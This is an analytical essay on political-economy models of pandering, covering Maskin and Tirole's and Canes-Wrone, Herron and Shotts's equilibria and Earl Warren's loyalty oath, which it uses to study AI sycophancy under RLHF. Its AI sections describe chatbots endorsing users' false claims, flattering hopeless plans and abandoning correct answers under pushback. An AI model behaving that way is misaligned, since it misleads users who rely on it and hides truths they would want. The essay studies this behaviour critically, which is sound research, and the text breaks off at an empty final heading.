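# When an approval-seeking agent tells its principals unwelcome truths

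## What is pandering, and how does it resemble AI sycophancy?

Pandering, as political scientists and economists use the word, means choosing what people think is best for them while knowing that something else would serve them better. Elected officials are tempted to pander because the voters who judge them usually know less about a decision than they do. Since the early 2000s, researchers have built mathematical models of when officials pander and when they tell the public something it doesn't want to hear. Chatbots trained on human approval seem to have a similar problem. They tend to agree with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. If the similarity is more than superficial, the political models might predict when an AI system will contradict its user.

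### Earl Warren and the loyalty oath

In February 1950 the Regents of the University of California, its governing board, voted 12 to 6 that faculty members must sign an oath by 30 April denying any allegiance to Communism or lose their jobs at the end of June. Earl Warren, the state's Republican governor and a future chief justice of the United States, voted against (Shetty, 2018, *Throwback Thursday*). Four days later he put his opposition on record, though he added that Communists should not teach at the university, according to *Gov. Earl Warren Opposes University of California Loyalty Oath*, an entry in an online calendar of civil liberties history.

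On 20 September, seven weeks before he stood for re-election, Warren asked the legislature for a loyalty pledge from every public employee in California. He signed the resulting law, the Levering Act, on 3 October. It declared all public employees to be civil defence workers. *Pockman v. Leonard*, which Chief Justice Gibson (1952) decided for the California Supreme Court, began when a state college withheld an associate professor's salary because he would not take the loyalty oath the law required.

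Snyder (2011), writing about the work of the Stanford political economist Kenneth Shotts, presents this as a textbook case of pandering. Polls showed that the public was frightened and favoured anti-Communist laws. Warren's Democratic opponent, James Roosevelt, a son of Franklin Roosevelt, was making an issue of Communist infiltration. Shotts reads Warren's later writings as showing that he knew the oath violated the spirit of the First Amendment and probably wouldn't work. The case counts as pandering only if Warren knew this, since a governor who had come to believe in loyalty oaths would merely have changed his mind.

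He might have. The Korean War broke out in June 1950, after Warren took his first position and before he took his second. *Warren Asks Loyalty Pledge By Legislature* (1950), an Associated Press story in the Anaheim Gazette, reports that he warned of an atomic attack on California and of "imminent danger" of sabotage while the conflict with Soviet Russia lasted. It also says his earlier silence had threatened to cause a clash in the legislature over a string of loyalty bills from individual members, so he may also have wanted to pass one bill in place of the rest.

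Warren's election fits the pandering explanation poorly. Chipman (2016) reports in *Political Machinations* that Shotts expects politicians to be most tempted to pander in close races, and Snyder describes Warren's race as difficult. But both candidates had entered both major parties' primaries in June, and Warren had received about 1.8 million votes across the two to Roosevelt's 1.1 million. In November, Warren won by 65% to 35%. He could have been nervous anyway, and nobody in September knew the final margin. Still, the case for pandering depends heavily on what he wrote afterwards, which is weaker evidence of his beliefs in 1950 than a private letter from that September would be.

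### Principals, agents and the popular action

Economists describe situations like Warren's in terms of a principal and an agent. The principal, here the voters, is the party whose interests are at stake and who judges the agent. The agent is the better-informed party who acts or advises and is then judged.

The popular action is the one the principal thinks is right before learning what the agent knows. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) models this with an official who must choose between two actions, *a* and *b*. Only one is best for the voters. They don't know which, but they believe it is *a* with probability *p*, which is more than one half, so *a* is the popular action. *p* measures how much the voters know about the issue, so it is closer to one half for technical questions and higher for familiar ones, including those that depend mostly on basic values.

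An agent panders when it chooses the popular action even though its own information indicates that the other action would serve the principal better. Shotts calls the opposite leadership, and Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics* quotes him defining it as doing what is in the voters' interest "even if the people disagree".

Suppose *p*, the probability that the popular action is right, is 0.7. An agent who knows the right action and takes it is right every time. An agent who knows the right action but always takes the popular one is right seven times in ten, exactly as often as the voters would have been if they had decided for themselves. The voters gain nothing from his expertise, because it could only help them in the other three cases, and in those he still does what is popular. Agreement with public opinion is by itself poor evidence of pandering, since a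 candid agent who knew the right action would also take the popular one seven times in ten.

Maskin and Tirole concede that some people would call pandering to public opinion "responsiveness". They argue that voters hand decisions to representatives because representatives can judge better, so a representative who suppresses his judgement defeats the purpose. They side with George Clymer, a delegate to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, who held that a representative's task was "to think for and not with his constituents". Others have thought that representatives should do what their voters tell them. In the eighteenth century, voters in France and in several American states gave their deputies instructions, and a deputy who took that arrangement seriously would have had to carry them out, whatever he privately knew.

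Even on Clymer's view, following public opinion is often innocent. An official who knows no more than the voters should take the popular action, since it is more likely than not to be right. On a question of values, voters may already know what they want, so expertise has little to add. And an official whose aims differ from the public's may do the right thing only because an election is coming. For example, a governor who would like to route a road past a donor's land may build it where people need it instead. Maskin and Tirole count this discipline as one of the main benefits of elections. Following opinion becomes a fault only when the agent knows something the principal doesn't, and that knowledge favors a different action.

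Warren's oath raised both a question of values and a question of fact. How much liberty to give up for security is largely a question of values. If he and the voters disagreed only about that, one could argue that he was right to yield, though one could also argue that the majority had no right to trade away the rights of a minority of dissenting professors. Whether an oath would stop a saboteur is a question of fact. Yielding fits the definition of pandering because Warren apparently believed the oath wouldn't work.

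### What the principal doubts, and what it gets to see

An agent has a reason to pander only if the principal is unsure about his motives or his ability. In Maskin and Tirole's model, the doubt is about motives. Voters can't tell whether an official is congruent, meaning that he wants what they would want if they were fully informed. In the model that Shotts built with Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Herron, the doubt is about ability, and the official is trying to show that he is well informed. A Californian who watched Warren oppose the Regents' oath in February 1950 could have suspected him of being soft on Communism, or could have thought that he meant well but had misjudged the danger. Either suspicion loses an official votes, but it takes different behaviour to allay each one, and the two models differ on exactly when an agent defies his principal.

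Three things about the agent's situation matter throughout. The first is outcome observability, written as *q* in the models, which is the chance that the principal learns whether the choice was right before judging the agent. Snyder reports a result from a model by Shotts and Scott Ashworth, in which voters keep an incumbent who took the popular action unless it is proved wrong, and keep one who took the unpopular action only if it is proved right. The popular action is therefore safer when proof is rare. In Warren's case, proof was very unlikely. Seven weeks was too short, and a California without sabotage would have looked the same whether the oath had worked or there had been no saboteurs.

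Time horizon, meaning both the time left before the judgement and the length of the career that may follow it, has its effect partly through *q*. Shotts told Chipman that a newly elected leader who does something unpopular but right has years for the results to show and may even gain votes by it, while a leader who does the same a month before the election mostly faces anger. He thinks this helps explain why politicians who know the economists' case for free trade become less supportive of it as elections approach.

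An agent's reputation is what the principal believes about his motives or ability, which the principal revises after each choice. An agent who didn't care about being kept on could ignore his reputation. His office motive, written δ, is how much he cares about being kept on relative to getting the present decision as he prefers.

### Training on approval, and sycophancy

A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, first learns to predict text, which gives it a great deal of knowledge but no particular inclination to be helpful. In a later stage of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will like. They then gradually adjust the language model to produce answers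 that the reward model scores highly. This process rewards truth only as far as the raters recognise it and prefer it. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting models as learning to optimise for human approval, which need not coincide with truthful or helpful answers. RLHF is one of several components of a modern system, and experiments are needed to establish how it produces agreement.

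Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to endorse or flatter a user's view or conduct beyond what the evidence supports. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) divide it by whether the system endorses a factual claim, an evaluation or a feeling. A chatbot might agree that Sydney is the capital of Australia, call a hopeless business plan promising, or assure someone that their fury at a friend is entirely justified.

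Only part of this is pandering in the strict sense. If nothing in the system marks Canberra as Australia's capital, its agreement that the capital is Sydney reflects ignorance, like that of an official who knows no more than the voters. When the subject is the user's feelings, there may be no fact for the system to suppress. The political models apply to cases where the system has better information than its answer conveys.

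Such cases are hard to isolate with the tests that Batzner and colleagues review. One common test asks a model a question, waits for a correct answer, and then asks "Are you sure?" A model that switches to a wrong answer may be pandering, since it gave the right one first, but its answer may also have been unstable and might have changed after any follow-up. Another test has the user introduce himself, say as a doctoral student in computer science, and checks whether the answers shift to suit him. Some shifting is welcome, because a doctoral student and a child of ten should get different explanations of the same algorithm. Batzner and colleagues complain that researchers have not clearly distinguished sycophancy from personalisation, which is the same distinction as that between pandering and responsiveness. The political definition suggests that adapting to the user is a fault when it hides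 something the system has grounds to think true and the user would want to know.

The parts of the political models correspond to parts of the AI case roughly as follows.

| In the political models | In the AI case | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | User, or the rater who compares answers in training | The raters who shaped the system are mostly not the users it serves |
| Popular action | The answer the user already believes | The system often has to guess this from how the user words the question |
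| Private information | What the model represents as true: an internal pattern that tracks the right answer, whatever answer it gives | Researchers have to infer it, and it may not exist |
| Re-election | Reward in training, or the user's continued use | Reward changes the system, whereas re-election only keeps an official in place |
| Outcome known before the vote | Approval given after the results of the advice are in | Raters usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it |

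### Agreement without a motive

The models of pandering all assume an agent who wants something. On Shotts's reading, Warren chose with a coming election in mind. A language model may have no such motive. Du and colleagues' central contrast is that human flattery is deliberate and serves the flatterer's goals, while AI sycophancy emerges from training data, optimisation objectives and design choices. Batzner and colleagues point out that the word "sycophancy" suggests calculated insincerity, and recommend a more neutral term such as "agreeableness bias" wherever researchers have not measured how people perceive the behaviour. Neither paper tests whether anything inside a model resembles a wish for approval, so these conceptual arguments establish only that such a wish can't be taken for granted.

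Elections can also produce agreement without a motive to please, because they remove officials as well as discipline them. If voters kept throwing out every governor who opposed loyalty oaths, they would end up with governors who sincerely believed in the oaths and so weren't pandering by supporting them. RLHF could work the same way, strengthening whatever in the model happened to produce agreement until the model agreed without seeking approval.

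These two possibilities look alike from the outside until the incentives change. An agent that wants approval should become more candid when it learns that the user will find out the truth before judging its answer. A system with a settled habit of agreeing would keep agreeing unless its training had included such cases, and only different training would change the habit. The political models would not describe a choice that such a system makes in the conversation, but they could still help predict which habits a given way of giving approval is likely to produce.

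## When does an agent that wants to seem well-intentioned defy its principal?

An official who wants to keep his job may still defy the voters if the decision matters more to him than the job, or if he expects them to find out in time that he was right. Maskin and Tirole formalize both reasons in a model where voters doubt an official's motives. A reader can check the model's main thresholds by hand.

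### Two decisions and an election

The model has two periods. In the first, an official who knows which action is right chooses between *a* and *b*. Action *a* is the popular one, and it is right with probability *p*. Voters then either re-elect him or replace him with someone drawn at random from the same pool of candidates. In the second period, the winner decides a new question and does whatever he prefers, because he faces no further election.

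A share π of the candidates, more than half, are congruent. The rest always want whichever of *a* and *b* is worse for the voters. Real politicians are rarely this opposed to voters' interests, but Maskin and Tirole say their qualitative results would hold if badly motivated officials merely disagreed with the voters more often than congruent ones do.

Let *G* be what an official gains from getting the decision he prefers, *R* the perks and prestige of another term, and β the discount factor he applies to the future. Staying in office is worth β(*G* + *R*) to him. Dividing that by *G* gives his office motive, δ. An official with a δ of 2 values re-election twice as much as getting his way now.

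If the voters learn in time whether the official's action was right, which happens with probability *q*, they keep him if it was right and dismiss him if it was wrong. Otherwise they judge him by the action alone.

### When the voters never find out

Suppose *p* = 0.7, π = 0.6 and *q* = 0. If δ is below 1, each official follows his own preference, so a congruent official chooses *a* 70% of the time and a badly motivated one 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an official who chose *a* is congruent with probability 0.42/0.54, or about 0.78, and one who chose *b* with probability 0.18/0.46, or about 0.39. A replacement would be congruent with probability 0.6, so the voters keep officials who chose *a*, the popular action, and dismiss those who chose *b*, including some who were congruent and right.

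These voters want the right action rather than flattery. They punish the unpopular action only because, knowing nothing else, they think someone with bad motives is more likely to take it.

Once δ is above 1, the job is worth more to an official than the decision, and every official chooses *a* whatever he knows. Maskin and Tirole call this full pandering. It is an equilibrium, meaning that neither the officials nor the voters could do better by changing only their own behaviour. But if everyone chooses *a*, voters learn nothing from seeing it, and it isn't obvious why they would punish *b*. Maskin and Tirole therefore assume that a tiny fraction of officials don't care about the job. Anyone who chooses *b* must be one of these, following his own preference, and so he is probably badly motivated. This gives voters a reason to punish *b*, so officials who do care about the job choose *a*.

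### When they sometimes find out

Now let *q* be positive, and consider a congruent official who knows that *b* is right. Suppose that voters who learn nothing keep an official only if he chose *a*. If he chooses *b*, he gets his way and keeps his job only if the truth comes out, which is worth 1 + δ*q*. If he chooses *a*, he gives up the decision and keeps his job unless the truth comes out, which is worth δ(1 − *q*). Pandering pays if the second amount is at least as large as the first, which simplifies to

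δ(1 − 2*q*) ≥ 1.

No value of δ satisfies this when *q* is one half or more. If voters have at least an even chance of learning the truth before they vote, a congruent official won't pander, however much he wants to stay in office.

A badly motivated official has to be bribed with his job to do the right thing. Suppose now that voters who learn nothing keep the incumbent whichever action he took. Choosing rightly secures the job, worth δ. Choosing what he prefers is worth 1 now, plus the job if the truth stays hidden, or 1 + δ(1 − *q*) in all. He therefore chooses rightly when

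δ*q* ≥ 1.

Every official then does the right thing in the first period. Maskin and Tirole call this forward-looking pandering, because the official caters to what the voters may know by election day. He chooses *b* whenever *b* is right, so this isn't pandering in the ordinary sense.

If δ*q* is below 1 but *q* is positive, there is an equilibrium between these extremes. Congruent officials choose the right action. A badly motivated official who knows that *b* is right takes *a*, as he would without an election. If he knows that *a* is right, he prefers *b* but sometimes takes *a* to look good. When *p* is 0.7, he takes *a* four times in seven. Maskin and Tirole call this partial pandering, though it benefits voters because the popular action is the right one here.

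At that frequency the voters' belief stays at 0.6 whichever action they see, so without news they don't mind whether they keep him. *How Accountable Should Public Officials Be?* (Maskin 2010), a set of lectures on the same model, gives the chance that they keep an official who chose *a* as (1 − δ*q*)/(δ(1 − *q*)). With δ at 2 and *q* at 0.25, that chance is one in three. Because the popular action gives so little job security, a congruent official who knows that *b* is right does better by choosing *b*, which is worth 1.5 to him, than by pandering, which is worth 0.5.

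Here are the equilibria for two strengths of office motive.

| Chance *q* that voters learn the truth in time | δ = 2 | δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full pandering | Full pandering |
| Between 0 and 0.25 | Full or partial pandering | Full or partial pandering |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | Partial pandering | Full pandering, or every official chooses rightly |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | Partial pandering | Every official chooses rightly |
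| Above 0.5 | Every official chooses rightly | Every official chooses rightly |

If the office motive doubles, congruent officials may pander until *q* reaches 0.375 instead of 0.25, but badly motivated officials can behave well from 0.25 upwards instead of 0.5. These two ranges of *q* overlap whenever δ is above 3.

In the overlap, officials' choices depend on how they expect voters to respond. Take δ = 4 and *q* = 0.3. If voters without news dismiss anyone who chose *b*, a congruent official who knows that *b* is right gets 2.2 from choosing it and 2.8 from pandering. If they keep him regardless, he gets 5 from choosing *b* and still gets 2.8 from pandering. The model doesn't determine which he will do, even when his motives and chance of vindication are fixed.

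### What the voters get out of it

Maskin and Tirole measure welfare by the expected number of right decisions out of two. They compare an elected official with a direct vote on each question and with a "judge", their term for an official who never faces re-election and so always follows his own preference. The results below are for *p* = 0.7 and π = 0.6.

| Arrangement | First decision | Second decision | Total |
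|---|---|---|---|
| Direct vote | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Unaccountable judge | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Elected official, full pandering | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Elected official, partial pandering, *q* = 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| Elected official who chooses rightly before the election | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Under full pandering, the official does what a direct vote would have done in the first period and what a judge would have done in the second. The total therefore always falls between theirs, so one of the two is at least as good. The direct vote is better when the voters' hunch is more reliable than the pool of officials, as it is here. If *p* were 0.6 and π were 0.8, the judge would score 1.6, the panderer 1.4 and the direct vote 1.2. The case for a judge is therefore strongest on technical questions, where the voters know little, provided that most candidates mean well.

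With these numbers, pandering helps the voters very slightly when *q* is zero. An elected official with a δ below 1, who never panders, gives them 1.296 right decisions, just fewer than the panderer does. Full pandering wastes what six in ten officials know, but it also stops the other four, who want the wrong thing, from choosing it.

All this assumes that the voters share one interest. Maskin and Tirole also consider a majority that knows *a* is best for itself, when *a* may badly harm a minority. An official who strongly wants to stay in office then sides with the majority, even if he would rather weigh both groups fairly. A judge does best if the minority's claim is likely to be the better one. As the majority's claim improves, a politician becomes the best choice, and then a direct vote. The professors who refused California's loyalty oath were a minority of this kind. Politicians can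 also court minorities. In *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, Maskin and Tirole model an official who spends on interest groups to show that he shares their concerns. They find that this can widen the public deficit when voters can't see how the spending affects it.

A politician can also share power with an unelected official, such as a judge or a bureaucrat. *The Unelected Hand?* (Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari, 2024) models a bureaucrat who sometimes overrides the politician. A good politician in this model panders to get re-elected so that he can make good decisions in his next term. That term is worth less to him if a bureaucrat may overrule him, so enough bureaucratic influence ends his pandering. But too much influence lets bureaucrats who may be corrupt decide policy, so an intermediate level can be best for voters.

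### Weighty decisions and ignorant officials

An official's δ can differ from one decision to the next. Suppose that a typical decision and the perks of office are each worth 1 to him, and that he doesn't discount the future. His δ is 2, and with no feedback he panders. If he faces a decision worth 3 to him, such as whether to go to war, keeping office is still worth 2, so his δ falls to 2/3. He then follows his own judgement, even if that means losing office. Maskin and Tirole conclude that the most important decisions should go to politicians rather than judges. A politician with a low δ decides no better than a judge would, but voters can learn about his motives from the decision and remove him.

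I doubt we can rely on the prediction outside the model, where voters, like officials, care more about important decisions. In the model, a single choice settles the election, however trivial it is. A real official can defy the public over something minor and expect voters to forget it, but an unpopular war may end his career. If the electoral penalty grows as fast as the official's own stake in the decision, he is as tempted to pander on important decisions as on minor ones.

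Pandering also affects what an official chooses to learn. Suppose that finding out which action is right lowers his payoff by 0.1. A judge who stays ignorant chooses *a* and is right 70% of the time. Information would let him get the other 30% right as well, which is worth 0.3 to him, so he seeks it. An elected official who would lose his job by choosing *b* gains less, because in those cases he has to give up the job to use what he has learned. He seeks the information only if the job is worth less than two thirds as much to him as choosing the right action. An official who expects to pander gains nothing from the information, since he would choose *a* anyway.

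The official would still pay for opinion polls, though. Maskin and Tirole concede that this may exaggerate the case against elections, because the public's beliefs may be some guide to what is right. Still, it shows a gap in the definition of pandering. An official who has avoided learning the truth isn't suppressing anything when he agrees with the voters, even though the same incentive led him to agree.

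### Why a known devil can be better

In Maskin and Tirole's model, voters are always better off with a congruent official. Kartik and Van Weelden (2017), in *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections*, nevertheless find that a known devil can be better than an unknown angel, in their phrase, because voters may prefer an official whose motives they know to be bad to one whose motives might be good.

In the model, an official privately observes the state of the world, then chooses between a low and a high action. The voters want the high action only if the state is above some threshold. A biased official has a lower threshold, so he takes the high action too often. That makes the low action a sign of good motives, and any official whose motives are in doubt takes it more often than he otherwise would. A small shift of this kind helps the voters, because it moves the biased official's threshold closer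 to theirs while barely changing the behavior of an official who already shares it. As officials care more about their reputations, both kinds take the low action almost regardless of the state. An official known to be biased has no reputation to protect, so he keeps responding to the state.

Kartik and Van Weelden give a numerical example of how large the difference can be. The actions are 0 and 2, and the voters want whichever is nearer to the state, which follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. The voters therefore prefer 2 when the state is above 1, while the biased official prefers it when the state is above 0.9. Left alone, he chooses wrongly only when the state falls between 0.9 and 1, which happens less than 1% of the time. An official who always chose 0 would be wrong about 90% of the time.

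In this example, voters expect the low action to be wrong. Officials take it anyway because of what it suggests about them, and Lodato and colleagues note that other writers call this posturing. An agent who cares about seeming well-intentioned may therefore do something that his principal neither needs nor expects to need.

The result holds only if the devil's bias is small enough that voters prefer his unguarded judgement to an official who ignores the facts. Kartik and Van Weelden point out that this condition fails in Maskin and Tirole's model, because a badly motivated official there always does the worst thing available. A known devil would get nothing right, while even full pandering gets seven in ten first decisions right.

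Kartik and Van Weelden cite Richard Nixon's opening to China. Voters already knew Nixon was an anti-communist, so he could visit, while a president with more moderate views might have stayed home for fear of looking soft. *Delegates or Trustees* considers officials who differ in ability as well as aims, and reaches the related conclusion that voters reward independent judgement mostly when they have little doubt about an official's preferences.

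Candidates can sometimes exploit this. In one of Kartik and Van Weelden's equilibria, congruent candidates always say that they share the voters' values, and biased ones say so only some of the time. When one candidate claims to be congruent and the other admits that he is biased, the voters elect the biased one more than half the time, because his admission assures them that he won't pander. The other candidate's claim is less reassuring, since it may be false, and even if it is true, he will feel pressure to live up to it.

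### How much depends on the assumptions

The best result, in which even badly motivated officials choose rightly, depends on the model ending after two periods. Maskin and Tirole say in a footnote that it disappears if there is an endless succession of officials with two-period careers. If every newcomer chose rightly in his first term, voters would do best to dismiss everyone after that term, because a newcomer would certainly be right and a veteran would be right only with probability π. No official could then save his job by being right. With an endless succession of officials, the outcome is close to partial pandering, even when δ*q* is above 1. I would therefore treat the figure of 1.6 as an upper limit.

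Kartik and Van Weelden (2018), in *Reputation Effects and Incumbency (Dis)Advantage*, study an endless series of elections with a two-term limit. They also find that concern for reputation can either improve first-term behaviour or lead to harmful pandering. In the first case, voters favour newcomers. In the second, they favour incumbents, who can stop pandering once re-elected. So pandering can persist over the longer horizon, and can even help panderers stay in office.

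Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, remove the term limit as well. In their model, voters can't see whether officials work or shirk, and good officials always work. If incentives are too weak to keep the other officials working all the time, every equilibrium eventually settles on a good official whom the voters keep forever. If incentives are strong, everyone may work constantly, but there are also equilibria in which shirkers keep returning to office. A long horizon can therefore sort good agents from bad. But the good officials in this model never have to choose between the right action and the one that makes them look good, so the result doesn't show whether a congruent official would pander along the way.

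The result also depends on the assumption that the official knows the right action for certain. Suppose his information is right 80% of the time, and that it favours *b* while the voters' prior for *a* is still 0.7. Combining the two, he should think *b* is right with probability 0.63. He has less to gain from defiance than an official who is sure, and he may be proved wrong if the truth comes out. Maskin and Tirole don't work through this case, but their method extends to it easily. With δ at 2, a congruent official now goes along with full pandering until *q* reaches about 0.69, whereas one who was sure would stop at 0.25. I think this is the most important amendment to the model, since few advisers are certain.

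However, imperfect information need not lead candidates to pander when they compete. *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (2024) describes an equilibrium in which office-seeking candidates with private but imperfect information do the opposite of pandering, and the voter is better off than if they pandered fully. She would be better off still if they pandered somewhat, because their positions would be more moderate.

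Voters can't bind themselves to keep a promise about whom they will re-elect. An official won't pander if the difference between his chances of re-election after *a* and after *b*, multiplied by δ, is no more than 1. With δ at 2 and no feedback, voters could promise to dismiss anyone who chose *b* and to toss a coin over anyone who chose *a*. Every official would then follow his own preference, and with the earlier numbers the voters would get about 1.25 right decisions, slightly more than from a judge. But once an official has chosen *a*, he is congruent with probability 0.78 and his replacement only with probability 0.6, so the voters will want to keep him rather than toss the coin. Maskin therefore calls the scheme most likely unenforceable. Appointing a judge works because voters then have no say in whether he stays, and a developer who fixes the rules of an AI's training in advance may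 be able to bind itself in a similar way.

Repeated elections might make up for voters' inability to commit. *Making Elections Work* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2022) gives conditions under which voters still come arbitrarily close to the best possible outcome. According to Kartik and colleagues, the construction demands a lot of voters, who must be almost perfectly patient and follow sophisticated punishment schemes.

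Real people may be less tempted to break the promise than the model assumes. In *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice* (Woon, 2014), 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, played Maskin and Tirole's game for money, with *p* = 0.6, π = 0.8 and no feedback before the vote. Voters re-elected 87% of politicians who chose the popular action and 55% of those who chose the unpopular one, whereas the model predicts 100% and 0%. Congruent politicians who knew the unpopular action was right pandered only 19% of the time.

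In the sessions where re-election was worth three times as much as the decision, congruent politicians were right not to pander. The gap in re-election rates was 30 points, so pandering would have gained them only 0.9 times the value of the decision. The voters' leniency had roughly the same effect as the coin toss would. Where re-election was worth seven times as much, pandering would have benefited them greatly, yet they did it only 18% of the time. They were learning, though, and the rate rose from 11% in early rounds to 25% in late ones. Students playing for a few dollars are a poor guide to career politicians, who I expect would learn faster.

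An earlier experiment suggests that voters may also punish more readily than the theory predicts. Woon (2012) found in *Democratic Accountability and Retrospective Voting* that participants strongly tended to judge politicians on past performance, even when the rational choice was whoever seemed likely to do best in future. This habit can make the threat of punishment credible, because voters who follow it will punish a bad decision even when they gain nothing by it.

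## When does an agent that wants to seem competent defy its principal?

In a 2001 model by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts, all officials want what the voters want and differ only in how good their information is. Some pander anyway, because a choice that voters think is mistaken makes an official look incompetent. Under certain conditions, they also defy voters who are right.

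### Able and less able officials

*Agency Problems in Political Science* (Devdariani 2022) restates the model in full. The model again has two periods with an election between them, and in each period the popular action *a* is right with probability *p*. Able officials always know which action is right, while less able ones get a signal that is right with probability *s*. An official knows whether he is able, but voters don't, and his reputation is the probability they assign to his being able. After seeing his choice, and sometimes its outcome, voters keep him if his reputation is better than the challenger's.

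The model requires *s* to be greater than *p*, so when a less able official's signal favours *b*, that option is more likely to be right, even after he allows for the voters' reasons to expect *a*. He therefore serves them best by following his signal.

An official gains 1 from each right decision he makes in office, and nothing from the job itself. His office motive δ is therefore the discount factor β if he is able, and β*s* if he is less able. Both are below 1, so an able official never panders. He would be giving up a certain right decision now for at most one later. Only less able officials are tempted to pander. If office also brought perks, an able official's δ could rise above 1, and he would face the same temptation as the congruent official in Maskin and Tirole's model.

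### Three challengers

Suppose *p* is 0.7, half of all officials are able, and *s* is 0.8. If everyone follows his information, able officials choose *a* 70% of the time. Less able ones choose it 62% of the time, because their mistakes push their choices towards an even split. Choosing *a*, the popular action, is therefore a mild sign of ability. An official who chose *a* is able with probability 0.35/0.66, or 0.53, and one who chose *b* with probability 0.15/0.34, or 0.44. If voters learn that he was right, that probability is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, whichever action he took. If they learn that he was wrong, it is zero, because able officials don't make mistakes.

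The voters' decision then depends on the challenger's reputation.

| Challenger's reputation | Chose *a*, outcome unknown | Chose *b*, outcome unknown | Known to be right | Known to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Keep | Keep | Keep | Dismiss |
| 0.50 | Keep | Dismiss | Keep | Dismiss |
| 0.54 | Dismiss | Dismiss | Keep | Dismiss |
| 0.60 | Dismiss | Dismiss | Dismiss | Dismiss |

Against the challenger at 0.40, the incumbent is safe unless voters catch him in a mistake, so he follows his signal to make a mistake less likely. Against the challenger at 0.54, he survives only if voters learn that he was right, so he has even more reason to follow it. If the signal favours *b*, the unpopular action gives him the better chance of re-election. The second case is rare in the example because it requires a challenger between 0.53 and 0.56. That range is narrow because less able officials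 are right so often that one success is weak evidence of ability.

The temptation to pander arises when the challenger is at 0.50. A less able official whose signal favours *b* should think *b* right with probability 0.24/0.38, or 0.63. Call this probability *P*, and let *q* again be the chance that voters learn the outcome in time. Choosing *b* is worth *P* now, and it keeps him in office only if voters learn that he was right. Choosing *a* is worth 1 − *P* now, and it keeps him in office unless they learn that he was wrong. Pandering pays when

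δ(1 − 2*qP*) ≥ 2*P* − 1.

If *P* is 1, this is Maskin and Tirole's condition for a congruent official who knows that *b* is right. Here the official is unsure, so he has less to lose by pandering. If he hardly discounts the future, his δ is about 0.8, and he is tempted to pander when *q* is below about 0.53.

Less able officials can't always choose *a*, though, because then only able ones would ever choose *b*, and choosing *b* would prove ability. Against a challenger at 0.50, less able officials pander about 21% of the times their signal favours *b*. Both kinds of official then choose *a* 70% of the time, so voters learn nothing about ability from the choice itself.

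This pandering does the voters little harm. It changes 8% of a less able official's decisions, and those were close calls, so he is right 78% of the time instead of 80%. He also panders less as the race becomes less even. By the same method, he panders 11% of the time when his signal favours *b* if the challenger is at 0.47, and 7% if the challenger is at 0.52. If the challenger is below 0.44 or above 0.53, he doesn't pander at all.

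Shotts made the same point less formally to Chipman. He said that a politician who is far ahead can safely ignore the pressure to pander, and that one who is far behind may choose an unpopular policy that serves the voters and hope they come to support it.

Luck can also decide how close a race is. Late in 2014 Georgia's currency, the lari, fell sharply against the dollar. Many Georgians earned lari but owed dollars, and they turned against a government that could do little about the exchange rate. Devdariani adds such shocks to the 2001 model. The official sees the shock coming, but voters feel only how well off they are and can't separate the effect of the shock from that of the official's policy.

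If the shock is large, it decides the election, so the official may as well do what he thinks is right. If it is small, voters can tell from their own circumstances whether his policy worked, so being right also helps him keep his job. He panders only when the shock is moderate. After a moderately bad shock, the popular action may be his only chance of keeping his job. After a moderately good one, it protects him if his policy fails, since voters may forgive a popular mistake. The prediction that trailing officials try to be right is therefore less secure than the simpler model suggests, because an official who expects a moderately bad year is also trailing, but he panders.

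### Defying voters who are right

So far, *q* has been the same for both actions. But some actions reveal their own results. Suppose the public wants to keep an old bridge open, and the mayor must decide whether to dismantle it. If he takes it down, engineers will find out whether the steel was sound, but if he leaves it up, perhaps no one will find out before the election.

Now suppose the mayor is behind in the race and his own information indicates that the bridge is safe, as the public believes. If he leaves it open, he will lose. If he dismantles it and the steel turns out to be rotten, voters will think he is an able official who saw what they had missed. He may therefore take down a bridge he believes is sound. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts call this fake leadership.

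Let *P* now be the probability he gives to the popular action being right, after a signal that favours it. In the extreme case, voters always learn the outcome of *b* and never that of *a*, and they keep him only if they learn that he was right. Choosing *a* is worth *P*. Choosing *b* is worth 1 − *P* now and, if it succeeds, another term, so fake leadership pays when

(1 − *P*)(1 + δ) > *P*.

With the numbers used so far, a less able official never gains by choosing *b* when his signal favours *a*. That signal makes him 90% sure that *a* is right. He would choose *b* only if he valued re-election more than eight times as much as getting the present decision right, but in this model δ, the relative value of re-election, is below 1.

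Fake leadership occurs only when the question is more uncertain and the official's information is worse. Suppose that *p* is 0.52, *s* is 0.55, half of officials are able, and the challenger's reputation is 0.60. A less able official whose signal favours *a* is then only 57% sure that *a* is right. With δ at 0.55, following his signal is worth 0.57 to him, but defying the voters is worth 0.67 if they always keep an official who defied them and was right.

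As with pandering, he can't do this every time, because a success would then be such weak evidence of ability that it wouldn't save him. In equilibrium, he does it about 26% of the time when his signal favours *a*, and about 12% of all unpopular choices are fake leadership.

This kind of gamble is impossible in the model once *p* is above about 0.56, even in the extreme case. Perks of office would make it possible on less evenly balanced questions. With δ at 2, it could be worthwhile when *p* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.65. The gamble also depends on what causes the difference in observability. Devdariani finds that voters who choose for themselves which outcomes to look into never give an official a reason for fake leadership.

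The same difference in observability has the opposite effect on an official who is ahead. He was the safest when both outcomes were equally visible, and now he panders most. In the first example, with the challenger at 0.40, suppose that voters always learn the outcome of *b* and never that of *a*. A less able official whose signal favours *b* gets 1.14 from choosing it, because he loses his job if he is wrong, and 1.17 from choosing *a*, which nobody will check. He therefore panders every time, and voters keep him because an official who chose *a* is able with probability 0.41, slightly above the challenger's 0.40.

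### When the less able know no more than the voters

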